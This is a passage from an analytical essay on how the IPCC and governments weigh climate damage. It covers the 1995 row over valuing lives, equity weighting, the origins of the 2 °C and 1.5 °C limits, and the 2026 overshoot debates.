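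By 2022, the midpoints of the two transitions to high risk were 0.25 °C apart, down from 1.5 °C in 2014.

### The price of a life in 1995

Governments had already fought over totals in 1995, when economists drafted a chapter on the social costs of climate change for that year's report. Those costs included deaths, which the economists had to express in money. The usual method is to ask what people will pay to reduce a risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to remove a danger that is likely to kill one of them, together they value one "statistical life" at $1 million. People with little money cannot pay much, so the method assigns lower values to lives in poor countries.

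The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the draft valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, gave the values as £940,000 for Europe and North America, £180,000 for the former Soviet Union and £62,500 for developing countries. Most of the deaths would occur in developing countries, so the low values there reduced the total damage estimate. The draft put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5–2% of world output. Some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were higher, so a reader could conclude that letting the climate change was cheaper.

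India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers in other countries before the Berlin climate conference that spring, calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory" and saying he wanted them "purged from the process". Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, called them "ludicrous". Aubrey Meyer, who ran the Global Commons Institute, a London campaign group, spoke of the "economics of genocide". He also pointed out that the values assumed people in poor countries would stay poor, while the IPCC's own emissions projections assumed they would grow richer. If they did, they would pay more to avoid dying.

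At a meeting in Geneva in late July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the chapter's summary. They wanted every life valued equally, preferably at the higher figure. The chapter's authors refused to change their text, and IPCC rules required the summary to reflect it, so the meeting ended in deadlock.

The economist David Pearce of University College London, who led the chapter, defended it as a matter of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He told Times Higher Education that the chapter "simply says that people value risks differently", and that their incomes affect the valuation. He said a common value might be legitimate, but the IPCC had not asked his team for one, and there was no scientific basis for using the highest value. He also denied that the chapter was an argument for doing nothing. His co-authors included Rajendra Pachauri,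 according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Eight years later, as IPCC chairman, Pachauri told governments that the panel could not make value judgments for them.

Pearce had a good case as long as the numbers only described what people would pay for safety, since a Bangladeshi farmer has less to spend on it than a Swiss banker. But adding those payments together to judge a global policy treats the banker's death as many times worse. The chapter acknowledged this, explaining that anyone who considered the distribution of income unjust could correct for it when combining countries, and that weights inversely related to income would make all lives count equally. The headline figure of 1.5–2% did not include that correction.

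The IPCC *Summary for Policymakers* that governments eventually approved warned about the method without withdrawing the estimates. It stated that economists had no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, and that nearly all the literature valued lives in developing countries less. In place of 1.5–2%, it reported damage of "a few per cent of world GDP". It added that valuing every life at the global average could leave the total unchanged but would greatly increase the developing countries' share, while using the rich countries' value would increase the total several-fold.

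An example shows why the two corrections differ so much. Suppose 1,000 people die in a rich country, where each death is valued at $1.5 million, and 1,000 die in a poor one, where each is valued at $100,000. The total is $1.6 billion, and the poor country's share is about 6%. Valuing every death at the average, $800,000, leaves the total unchanged but raises the poor country's share to half. Valuing every death at $1.5 million raises the total to $3 billion, and the increase would be larger if most of the deaths were in the poor country. Pearce was therefore right that averaging the values would hardly change his conclusion about the total, and the governments were right that it would completely change the picture of who was suffering.

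The critics Meyer and Cooper (1995) went much further in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, which put the damage in 2050 at 12–130% of world output. They valued every life at $1.5 million. They also priced other losses at rich-country rates, objecting that the economists had valued a hectare of Chinese wetland at a tenth as much as one in the developed world. In addition, they included deaths from malaria and malnutrition and allowed for faster warming. Because they changed so much at once, their range doesn't show how much of the damage depended on the value assigned to a life.

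Meyer and Cooper also argued that economists should measure a loss by the compensation people would accept for it, not by what they would pay to avoid it. Income limits what people can pay but not what they would accept, although the amount they would accept also tends to vary with income. The principle is reasonable when one group harms another, since victims shouldn't have to buy their own safety. But it can produce totals larger than the world's annual output, which nobody could pay.

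### How equity weighting works

Two years later, three of the economists set out a way to correct the total. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997), in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*, kept the estimates of what people in each country would pay, but proposed multiplying them by an "equity factor" before adding them up. The standard formula is:

total = sum of each loss × (average income / own income)^η

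Equity weighting reflects the idea that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* (Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, 2007) assumes that the value of a dollar to someone with income *c* is proportional to *c*^−η, so a small loss reduces that person's wellbeing roughly in proportion to the loss times *c*^−η. Dividing by the value of a dollar to someone on average income converts the lost wellbeing back into money and gives the weight in the formula.

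The exponent η (eta) sets how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. At η = 0, a dollar counts the same for everybody. At η = 1, losing 1% of income counts the same for everybody. As η becomes very large, only the poorest person's losses matter.

Suppose the world has two populations of equal size. In one, everyone earns 40,000 a year and loses 400 to climate change. In the other, everyone earns 2,000 and loses 200. The rich lose 1% of their income and the poor lose 10%. If we add the losses without weighting them, one rich and one poor person together lose 600 of their combined income of 42,000, or 1.4%, and the rich person bears two thirds of that loss.

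Average income is 21,000. With η = 1, the weight for the rich is 21,000/40,000, or 0.525, and the weight for the poor is 21,000/2,000, or 10.5. The weighted losses are 210 for the rich and 2,100 for the poor. The total is 2,310, or 5.5% of combined income, and the poor bear over 90% of it. The climate and the damage are unchanged. The table also shows results for two other values of η.

| η | Weighted loss, one person from each population | Share of combined income | Part borne by the poor |
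|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1.4% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 938 | 2.2% | 69% |
| 1 | 2,310 | 5.5% | 91% |
| 2 | 22,160 | 53% | over 99% |

The weighted total in the last row measures harm in units of what a dollar means to a person on average income. It is not money that anybody loses, since the poor do not have 22,000 to lose. The total changes with the unit. With η = 1, the same harm comes to 4,400 in a rich person's dollars and 220 in a poor person's. Anthoff and his co-authors found that their estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide could differ a hundredfold depending on which region's income they used as the reference. A headline figure is therefore hard to interpret without its reference income.

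The costs of climate policy need the same weights as the damage. Suppose that cutting emissions would prevent both losses but cost each rich person 1,000. Without weights, the policy costs 1,000 to save 600. With η = 1, the weighted cost is 525 and the weighted saving is 2,310. If the poor had to pay the 1,000 instead, the weighted cost would be 10,500, and the policy would be far worse than doing nothing. Equity weights don't always favour cutting emissions, because the result depends on who pays.

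Under the same formula, all lives count equally if people value their own safety in proportion to income and η is 1. If people value their lives at 50 times their annual income, the rich person's life in the example is worth 2 million and the poor person's 100,000. Weights with η = 1 turn both into 1.05 million. In 2001, the IPCC's *Working Group III* described applying average damages to everyone as a special case of income weighting, and the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) said the 2001 report had recommended a uniform value for statistical lives. But with η = 2, the poor person's life would count twenty times as much as the rich person's, which few people would defend. Fankhauser and his co-authors likewise found that equal values fit many reasonable ways of measuring welfare, but not all.

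### Leaving the weights out

An unweighted total makes an ethical assumption, even though it may look neutral. It gives the same result as the formula with η = 0, which assumes that a dollar matters as much to someone on 40,000 a year as to someone on 2,000, and hardly anyone believes that. In its 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued deaths around the world in proportion to each country's income, so one Swiss life counted for about as much as twenty Bangladeshi ones. Yet the agency gives every American life the same value, even though richer Americans would pay more to protect theirs. In effect, it applied equity weights within the United States but not between countries.

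Economists who leave out weights usually reply that a government should first choose the policy with the greatest total benefit, and then use taxes and payments to share that benefit fairly. This works quite well within a country that has a tax system. The 1995 summary accepted separating these two steps, but only if institutions exist, or can be created, to redistribute the costs of climate change. Compensation between countries is much less certain, and a farmer harmed by climate change may never receive it.

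Kolstad, Urama and colleagues (2014), in *Social, Economic, and Ethical Concepts and Methods*, concluded with medium confidence that distributional weights "may be advisable" in cost-benefit analysis. They noted that ethical theories commonly imply such weights but that much of the practice leaves them out. The confidence rating is odd for an ethical claim, since the IPCC otherwise uses it for findings about things like ice sheets and crop yields. It can describe how far philosophers and economists agree, but their agreement doesn't settle the question the way a measurement might.

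Choosing η mixes facts with values. Researchers can study how much an extra dollar improves people's lives, and can estimate η from how people behave towards risk. Kolstad and colleagues describe a separate view called prioritarianism, which gives extra importance to any improvement in the life of someone who is badly off, even after allowing for what money can do. In symbols, the value of an outcome is:

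V = v(w₁) + v(w₂) + … + v(w_J)

Each *w* is one person's wellbeing over a lifetime. A utilitarian adds up the *w*'s as they are. A prioritarian adds up *v*(*w*) instead, where *v* is a function that rises more slowly at higher levels of wellbeing, so the same improvement counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. No study of how people spend money can show which is right.

Some economists instead infer η from existing government policies, such as a country's taxes or foreign aid. Anthoff and his co-authors see good reasons for climate policy to be consistent with other policies, but they warn that a tax code may itself be unfair. The method would probably also give different answers for the same government, since most countries redistribute far more to their own citizens than to foreigners.

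The same η affects how much future people count. If incomes keep growing, the people who suffer most from climate change will be richer than we are, and a high η gives their losses less weight. A government that cares strongly about inequality may therefore give more weight to harm to poor people today and less to harm in the next century. Some economists also discount future wellbeing simply because it comes later. In an example from the 1995 summary, $1,000 of damage a hundred years from now is worth $370 today at a discount rate of 1% a year, but only $7.60 at 5%.

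Even with η fixed, the result depends on how finely researchers divide the world. Averages for large regions hide poor countries among richer neighbours. Anthoff and his co-authors found that adding up damage by country instead of by region more than doubled the estimate under some assumptions about incomes within each region.

### Reporting harm in several units

Another answer is to report different kinds of harm separately instead of converting them all into money. In 2000, Stephen Schneider and colleagues proposed five units for the harm from climate change: money lost, lives lost, quality of life, species or biodiversity lost, and effects on distribution and equity. Quality of life included forced migration, conflict over resources and the loss of cultural diversity or heritage.

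For the two populations above, this approach would report a monetary loss of 600, the number of deaths in each population, and the fact that the poor lost ten times as large a share of their income as the rich. Readers who care most about deaths would not have to accept somebody else's price for a life. This fits the IPCC's division of labour better than a single total does, because it leaves most of the weighing to decision-makers.

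Kolstad and colleagues give a deeper reason for separate units. Some values differ so much that there may be no definite way to weigh them against each other. Preserving a traditional culture and raising its members' incomes are an example. Many philosophers also hold that animals, species or ecosystems have value in their own right, apart from their value to people. If they do, the amount people would pay to protect them may leave out part of that value. In 2007, France and the United States objected to a single sentence about ethical and religious arguments in an IPCC chapter. Seven years later, the panel published a whole chapter on ethics and economics, with philosophers among its authors.

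Reporting harms in separate units still requires choosing what to count, such as deaths or lost years of healthy life. It also matters whether wellbeing is averaged or summed. A government that aims only to raise average wellbeing would not consider a collapse in the world's population bad in itself, provided the survivors live well, while one that aims to raise total wellbeing would consider it an enormous loss. Kolstad and colleagues report that there is no consensus about the value of population and that most work on climate policy ignores the problem.

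Measuring harm in five units also doesn't settle which policy is better. If one policy saves more lives and another saves more species, a government has to choose between them, and its choice will imply an exchange rate between lives and species even if nobody states it.

### No single figure in 2022

The 2022 report gave no single range for global economic damage. In their chapter on key risks, O'Neill and colleagues judged that the estimates varied too widely, and their methods were too hard to compare, to support a range with confidence. They noted, with low confidence, that the damage could be greater than earlier reports had suggested, because some newer estimates were higher.

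Some researchers estimate total damage by adding up results from separate models of farming, health, coasts and other sectors, so they miss whatever they have not modelled. Others compare past temperatures with past economic output and extend the relationship into the future. This captures effects nobody has listed, but it assumes that people will respond to lasting warming much as they did to unusually hot years.

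Much of the disagreement is about whether heat reduces output once or slows growth for years. If a hotter climate makes an economy 1% smaller than it would have been but doesn't affect its growth, the economy is still about 1% smaller at the end of the century. If the heat instead cuts growth by 0.2 percentage points every year for 80 years, the economy ends up about 15% smaller. O'Neill and his co-authors had medium confidence that extreme weather can reduce growth for up to 15 years afterwards, and high confidence that the harm to growth is worse in developing economies. They called the evidence on gradual, long-term climate change still limited.

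These disagreements are about facts, and better research could narrow them. But even if all economists agreed on the losses in every country, they would get different world totals if they used different values of η, which sets the weights. The IPCC gave no range, which avoided suggesting that it knew more than it did. But many people who needed a number took one from a single study.

### A retracted estimate

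In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published an unusually high estimate of climate damage in *Nature*. According to the press release, quoted in The Honest Broker's *Too Big to Fail* (2025), the world was already committed to losing 19% of its income by 2050, even if it cut emissions drastically at once. By the same account, this damage was six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. The Potsdam Institute also reported that the countries least responsible for climate change would lose 60% more income than richer countries. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the study to update its climate scenarios.

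*Nature* later published two critiques. The authors told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected their economic data and method. The journal decided the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, planning to submit a new version for review (Potsdam Institute, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). The amended results showed a smaller economic impact, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025).

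The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that a dispute about the true damage figure does not remove the threat. That is correct, since the evidence on heat deaths, crops and reefs does not depend on the retracted paper. But the retraction removes support for the claim that damage would be six times the cost of cutting emissions, and for the 60% figure, which came from the same calculations. The broader finding that poor countries lose a larger share of their income is much safer, because the IPCC had already reported it in 1995 from other studies.

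### What is a total good for?

In their 2017 review, O'Neill and colleagues note that global damage estimates are incomplete, represent abrupt and irreversible changes poorly, leave out effects that are hard to price, and can hide differences between places and periods. Better models and equity weights could reduce all of these weaknesses. But Kolstad and colleagues argue that when a country's emissions enrich its own people and harm people elsewhere, the victims may have a right to object even if the gains are larger than the losses. Neither better models nor equity weights protect that right, because a large enough gain can still outweigh the victims' losses. Small island states are an extreme case, since even their complete disappearance would barely change world output. They have campaigned for a limit of 1.5 °C.

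There is also a good case for counting total harm, because governments have limited money and what they spend on cutting emissions they cannot spend on vaccines or clean water. David Pearce made this point crudely when he said that valuing everyone equally would end with "allocating all our national income to life-saving", but he was right that a society has to limit what it spends on saving lives. Without some way of adding up benefits, a government cannot tell which programme would prevent more harm with another billion.

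Totals also protect people whose losses are small but widespread. If climate change costs a billion people $10 each and a million others $1,000 each, the second group is much easier to notice, but the first group loses ten times as much in all. Many complaints about totals are really about unweighted totals. If an economist publishes the losses for each country, the weights and the value of η, readers can replace any of them. They can't do this with the colours of a burning-embers column.

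A government also cannot avoid adding up harm by looking only at the people worst affected. Some coastal communities are already suffering severe impacts, so if severe harm to any group were enough to make warming dangerous, today's temperature would already be dangerous and no higher limit could be safe. A government that sets a higher limit has to decide how many people must suffer, and how badly, before the harm becomes unacceptable.

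## What happens when governments set the limit first?

In the IPCC's account of Article 2, scientists estimate the impacts of warming and governments then decide which are dangerous. The temperature limits in today's climate agreements came about in a different order. A few advisers proposed 2 °C on thin evidence, European governments adopted it, and small island states later bargained for 1.5 °C. Governments wrote both limits into the 2015 Paris Agreement and only then asked the IPCC to report on the impacts of 1.5 °C of warming.

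### Where 2 °C came from

*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the 2 °C limit to a passing remark in a 1975 paper by the economist William Nordhaus. He thought it reasonable to keep the climate within its natural long-term range, and wrote that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C above the temperature at the time would take the world outside anything observed for several hundred thousand years. He cited no data and called his own way of setting a standard "deeply unsatisfactory". By 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion. According to climatechange.ie's *How did we end up with a 2C climate limit?*, he also held that science alone cannot set a limit, because the choice depends on a society's values and available technology.

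Nordhaus had justified the limit by what the Earth had experienced before, but in 1990 it reappeared with a different justification. *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), a report for an international advisory group that was a forerunner of the IPCC, treated 2 °C as an upper limit, beyond which the risks of grave damage to ecosystems and of abrupt responses would "increase rapidly".

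In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a panel of scientists that advises the German government, came closer to deriving the 2 °C limit. It took the highest average global temperature of roughly the past 800,000 years, 16.1 °C, and added a tolerance of 0.5 °C to get a maximum of 16.6 °C. The temperature in 1995 was about 15.3 °C, which left room for 1.3 °C of further warming. The world had already warmed by 0.7 °C, so the limit was 2 °C above pre-industrial levels.

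The temperatures in this calculation are factual estimates, but the half degree of tolerance is a choice. Without it, the same calculation gives 1.5 °C. The premise that past temperatures are tolerable is also doubtful. Jaeger and Jaeger point out that the natural range includes an ice-covered Europe and sea levels that varied by more than 100 metres.

The council wrote its statement for the convention's first Conference of the Parties, in Berlin. Angela Merkel, then the German environment minister, chaired the meeting. Jaeger and Jaeger credit John Schellnhuber, who later chaired the council, with persuading her. In 1996 the Council of the European Union declared that it "believes" warming should not exceed 2 °C.

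### From a belief to "the scientific view"

When the EU restated its 2 °C limit in 2005, it said that ministers had adopted it on the basis of the IPCC's 1995 report, although that report had recommended no level. The EU also claimed that the limit's benefits outweighed its costs. It cited an estimate that 2.5 °C of warming would cost 1.5–2% of world output, the figure disputed in the 1995 row over the value of a life, and another that cutting emissions would slow growth by an average of 0.003% a year.

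Jaeger and Jaeger calculated from these figures that holding warming to 2 °C instead of 2.5 °C would save about 0.5% of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07%. If tightening the limit costs so little, governments should keep tightening it, to 1 °C or even 0.5 °C. Yet Nordhaus's own model had put the best long-term temperature at about 3.5 °C. Cost-benefit analysis could support almost any limit, depending on the assumptions, and the EU's figures did not support the 2 °C limit it had chosen.

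In 2009 the leaders of the G8 countries endorsed a 2 °C limit, and in December the Copenhagen Accord recognised "the scientific view that the increase in global temperature should be below 2°C". Scientists can estimate what 2 °C of warming would do to coral reefs, but it is a value judgment that the temperature *should* stay below that level, and the IPCC had repeatedly declined to make it. Jaeger and Jaeger describe a decades-long misunderstanding in which politicians thought they were following a scientific guideline while scientists regarded the guideline as political.

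The parties to the convention only took note of the Copenhagen Accord, which was not legally binding. A year later, in Cancún, they formally adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2 °C.

Jaeger and Jaeger nevertheless defend the 2 °C limit as a "focal point", a term from game theory. If a dozen strangers each win a million dollars for finding one another in Paris at noon, many of them will go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the others to think of it. A speed limit of 50 km/h works in a similar way. Nobody can show that 50 is better than 47 or 53, but everyone gains from having one limit, and 50 is easy to agree on. On this view, 2 °C only has to give governments and companies a common aim, whether or not it marks a threshold in the climate system.

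This focal-point argument is the best one for 2 °C, and it explains why the weak derivations did so little damage. But while strangers trying to meet in Paris don't care where they do so, governments cared very much which number they settled on, because some countries expected to lose their territory at less than 2 °C of warming. Jaeger and Jaeger thought 2 °C a much better focal point than 1.5 °C, though they accepted that another number might replace it.

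### The islands' half degree

The Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group of about forty island and low-lying countries, demanded a limit of 1.5 °C at Copenhagen under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". More than a hundred countries came to support that limit. In the accord, countries agreed to consider 1.5 °C in a review by 2015, and the Cancún agreements confirmed the review.

There was little evidence for a limit of 1.5 °C in particular. One study from 2001 had suggested that the number of people short of water would rise steeply with warming, which seemed to justify that limit, but the study did not account for people's ability to respond. The islands' case rested mainly on the judgment that no country should have to disappear so that others can keep burning coal.

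As part of the review, the convention held a "structured expert dialogue" from 2013 to 2015, in which delegates questioned more than seventy experts, including some who had written the IPCC's 2014 report. The dialogue's final report rejected the idea of 2 °C as a "guardrail" below which everyone is safe. It described 2 °C as a defence line that governments should hold stringently, and said less warming would be preferable. It acknowledged that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust, but still advised governments to push the line as low as possible. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the burning embers informed the dialogue and contributed to the stronger goal in Paris.

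The 2014 embers diagram already showed high risks below 2 °C, which was enough evidence that 2 °C is not safe, but it did not single out 1.5 °C. Advice to aim "as low as possible" goes further than the IPCC would, because it assumes that avoiding the harm is worth the cost. The dialogue belonged to the convention, so the IPCC's rule did not apply to it.

In Paris, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The island states got the 1.5 °C limit they wanted into the treaty, while governments that thought it unrealistic promised only to pursue efforts. The accompanying decision also states that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation, as the United States had insisted. The experts had found that harm would be serious below 2 °C, but the negotiators chose 1.5 rather than, say, 1.7, and distinguished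 "holding" from "pursuing efforts".

### A report to order

The Paris conference invited the IPCC to produce a special report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5 °C of warming and the emission pathways that would lead to it. The panel accepted in April 2016. Little research existed on the difference between 1.5 and 2 °C. Researchers had usually compared wider gaps, such as 2 and 4 °C, because the effects of a small difference are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather. Emissions modellers had mostly treated 2 °C as the ambitious case.

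Researchers therefore had to quickly produce studies for the IPCC, which could use only papers submitted by November 2017. Climate modellers in the HAPPI project simulated a decade of weather at recent temperatures, at 1.5 °C and at 2 °C, repeating each simulation many times so that the effect of half a degree would be clear. Other teams used models of the energy system and the economy to find ways of meeting the new limit. The IPCC's report included about ninety pathways that either keep warming below 1.5 °C or return it to that level by 2100, and cited more than 6,000 publications.

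The wording of the invitation also shaped the contents. After an opening chapter on framing, the report has one on emission pathways compatible with 1.5 °C and one on the impacts of 1.5 °C, followed by chapters on how to strengthen the global response and on development and poverty. Its main comparison, between 1.5 and 2 °C, is a comparison between the two numbers in the Paris Agreement. Governments approved the summary in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. These are some of its main findings, with one on heatwaves from the chapters:

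| | At 1.5 °C | At 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | Decline by a further 70–90% | Decline by more than 99% |
| Arctic Ocean free of sea ice in summer | About once a century | At least once a decade |
| Sea-level rise by 2100, from 1986–2005 | 0.26–0.77 metres | About 0.1 metres more |
| People facing a severe heatwave at least every five years | About 14% of the world | About 37% |
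| Insect species that lose over half their range | 6% | 18% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, against 2010 | Down about 45% | Down about 25% |
| Net-zero carbon dioxide emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |

The extra half degree between 1.5 °C and 2 °C matters far more for some things than for others. Most coral reefs would be lost at 1.5 °C, and practically all at 2 °C. Sea level in 2100 would be about 10 centimetres higher at 2 °C. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either projection, but it would still expose up to 10 million more people to the related risks if populations stayed at 2010 levels and nobody adapted. The IPCC also found that holding warming to 1.5 °C rather than 2 °C could reduce the number of people who are both exposed to climate risks and vulnerable to poverty by up to several hundred million by 2050.

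*Global Warming of 1.5 °C* states its findings conditionally to avoid recommending that limit. If governments want to limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot (a period above the limit before temperatures come back down), emissions have to fall by about 45% by 2030. A reader who thinks the cost is too high can accept that finding and still choose 2 °C. The report also splits the question of whether 1.5 °C is feasible into parts, such as whether it is physically possible, whether the technology can achieve it and whether institutions can manage it, instead of giving a single yes or no.

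Many people dropped the condition. Newspapers turned the 2030 figure into a warning that the world had twelve years left to avoid catastrophe, although nothing in the report suggests that catastrophe begins in 2030 or at 1.5 °C.

### Did answering the question endorse it?

Within months of the Paris conference, Mike Hulme, who wrote the history of the embers with Mahony, questioned whether researchers should reorganise their work around a number that negotiators had chosen. In 2020 Jasmine Livingston and Markku Rummukainen of Lund University argued in *Taking science by surprise* that the target had caught researchers unprepared, and that the effort to answer the question helped turn a political aim into an established subject of research. The French historian of science Hélène Guillemot described 1.5 °C as both necessary and inaccessible. Many scientists privately thought it was out of reach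 but accepted the commission.

The criticism is most persuasive on carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon. When modellers require a pathway to meet a limit that is nearly out of reach, and allow large-scale removal later in the century, the model will usually use removal to make up the missing cuts, because discounting makes a cost in 2080 look small beside a cost in 2025. Every pathway in the 2018 report with little or no overshoot used removal, from 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. World emissions were then about 40 billion tonnes a year. The choice of limit therefore put a barely tested technology into the scenarios, and its inclusion made it look like a normal part of climate policy.

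Global Warming of 1.5°C itself answers this objection. It says that removing carbon dioxide on a large scale is unproven and that relying on it is a major risk to meeting the limit. It also uses four pathways to illustrate the range. In one, people use much less energy, and the only removal comes from forests and other changes in land use. In another, energy crops with carbon burial remove nearly 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Readers can see how much each pathway depends on the technology and reject the ones they find implausible. As for accepting the commission at all, the IPCC exists to answer governments' questions, and refusing would have left them with a limit whose consequences nobody had assessed.

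That is a good defence of accepting the task, but it does less to justify the task's design. A comparison between 1.5 and 2 °C will nearly always favour 1.5 °C on impacts, just as a comparison between 1 and 1.5 °C would favour 1 °C. The invitation named only 1.5 °C. Governments could have avoided most of this problem by asking for the impacts of, and emission cuts needed for, a series of temperatures, including some that nobody had proposed as a limit.

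### To welcome or to note

Two months after approving the summary, governments met in Katowice, Poland, for the annual climate conference. Small island states, supported by the EU and many developing countries, wanted the conference to "welcome" the 2018 report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so the session ended without a text on the report.

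All four belong to the IPCC. That is compatible with their position, because a government can approve a summary as faithful to the chapters without liking what they contain. The argument was over whether the convention's members would treat the findings as a reason to act. The final decision a week later welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it, which let both sides avoid saying what they thought of the findings.

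### A court's reading of 1.5 °C

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an opinion on what governments must do about climate change. The opinion is not binding, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* explains, but it may influence other courts and negotiations. In it, the judges call 1.5 °C the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal".

The judges based their conclusion on what governments had agreed, not on their own assessment of how much warming is dangerous. They acknowledged that the Paris Agreement makes "well below" 2 °C the goal and 1.5 °C an additional effort. But in Glasgow in 2021 the parties recognised that impacts would be much lower at 1.5 °C than at 2 °C and resolved to pursue the lower limit, and in 2023 they encouraged one another to set targets in line with it. A later agreement between the parties on how to interpret a treaty counts in law.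 The judges also described the temperature goal as a "concretization" of the convention's aim of averting dangerous concentrations, which comes closer than anything before it to putting a number on "dangerous" in Article 2.

This fits well with the IPCC's position that interpreting Article 2 is up to the Conference of the Parties. But the judges also called 1.5 °C the "scientifically based consensus target", which again blurs the line between evidence and value judgment. The Glasgow statement matches the central comparison of the 2018 report, which governments had commissioned because they had already put 1.5 °C in the treaty. The comparison is correct, but it cannot show that 1.5 °C is the right limit. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the court itself recalled that even 1.5 °C is not considered safe for most nations and ecosystems.

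Cornerstone Barristers' *Bigger than we thought it was going to be* reports that some lawyers have asked whether the court was out of touch with reality in choosing a limit that the world was about to pass. The court's opinion partly answers them. The temperature goal applies to the parties as a whole, while each government has a duty of conduct, which includes making its best efforts and preparing national plans that reflect its "highest possible ambition". A government that does everything in its power has not broken this duty if the world still warms by more than 1.5 °C, but no government can excuse doing little by saying that the limit is lost.

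### Passing the limit

November 2026 was the first month on record to average more than 2 °C above pre-industrial levels, at 2.05 °C in the European ERA5 dataset (Hausfather, *The first month above 2C*, 2026), though other datasets may be slightly below 2 °C. A record El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide, accounts for much of the excess. The average for all of 2026 is virtually certain to exceed 1.5 °C, as it did in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

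Neither fact means that the world has broken the Paris limits, which refer to long-term warming. The IPCC uses a 20-year average, and by that measure Hausfather puts current warming at 1.4–1.5 °C. If recent trends continue, he expects the average to reach 1.5 °C between 2026 and 2029 and 2 °C between 2043 and 2047. An average centred on 2026 requires temperatures up to about 2036, so observations alone cannot confirm the crossing until years after it happens. Scientists can estimate it earlier, and Eos describes two 2025 studies which found that the world had probably already entered the 20-year period whose average will reach 1.5 °C.

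IPCC chair Jim Skea called crossing 1.5 °C "almost inevitable" in June (*Keynote address by the IPCC Chair, Jim Skea*, 2026). By November, according to the Turkish news site Haberler (*IPCC Başkanı Skea, 1,5 derece eşiğinin aşılmasının kaçınılmaz olduğunu söyledi*, 2026), he was calling it inevitable but said ambitious action could hold peak warming to about 1.8 °C and bring it back towards 1.5 °C by the end of the century. These are forecasts, so they stay within the panel's rule.

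The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has gone further and reinterpreted the limit. Its executive director, Inger Andersen, said in September that 1.5 °C "is still the goal" but that the world must now approach it "from above" (Fortune, 2026). In its October report on the gap between pledges and goals, UNEP replaced its 1.5 °C benchmark with the lowest overshoot it considers possible. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, reports that warming in this scenario would peak at 1.7–1.8 °C with a 66% chance, and be back at or below 1.5 °C by 2100 with a chance of about 50%. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45% from 2025 levels by 2035, whereas countries' new pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

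UNEP regards this path as still in line with the Paris Agreement. That is a generous reading, because the Paris text contains no probabilities, so someone had to decide that an even chance of returning was good enough.

Jaeger and Jaeger had foreseen the problem in 2010, when they wrote that overshooting a temperature limit is no more an argument against it than speeding is an argument against speed limits. The comparison supports keeping the limit as an aim, but it doesn't account for lasting damage from the overshoot. UNEP warns that every extra year above 1.5 °C raises the risk of irreversible change to ice sheets and coral, and cooling the air later will not bring back a species. Returning to 1.5 °C also requires the technology that worried critics of the 2018 report, most of which a few pathways could still avoid at the time. According to WRI's *Statement* (2026), the return will ultimately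 need net-negative emissions, which means removing more carbon dioxide than the world emits.

Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) complains that UNEP's September report on overshoot barely mentions phasing out fossil fuels. The same issue divided governments at the November conference in Antalya, Turkey. A draft of the main decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5 °C and resolved to limit the size and duration of the overshoot. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), a campaign group's account that puts most of the blame on the EU, reports that the EU insisted on including the transition away from fossil fuels, which many developing countries would not accept. The conference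 closed without adopting the decision or its paragraphs on overshoot.

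## Does the rule of being policy-relevant but not prescriptive hold in practice?

The IPCC avoids telling governments which climate policy to choose, so its rule against prescription holds in the narrowest sense. But authors can't assess climate policy without making value judgments, and an accurate finding can help one side in a negotiation. In 2014 governments deleted four figures about emissions from a summary, though none contained a recommendation. Since 2024 governments have been unable to agree even on when the next reports should appear.

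### Three demands in one phrase

The words "policy-relevant" and "prescriptive" do not appear in the panel's governing principles, IPCC (1998), which governments last amended in 2013. The principles require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", but they let authors discuss scientific, technical and socio-economic matters that bear on carrying out a particular policy, provided the treatment is objective.

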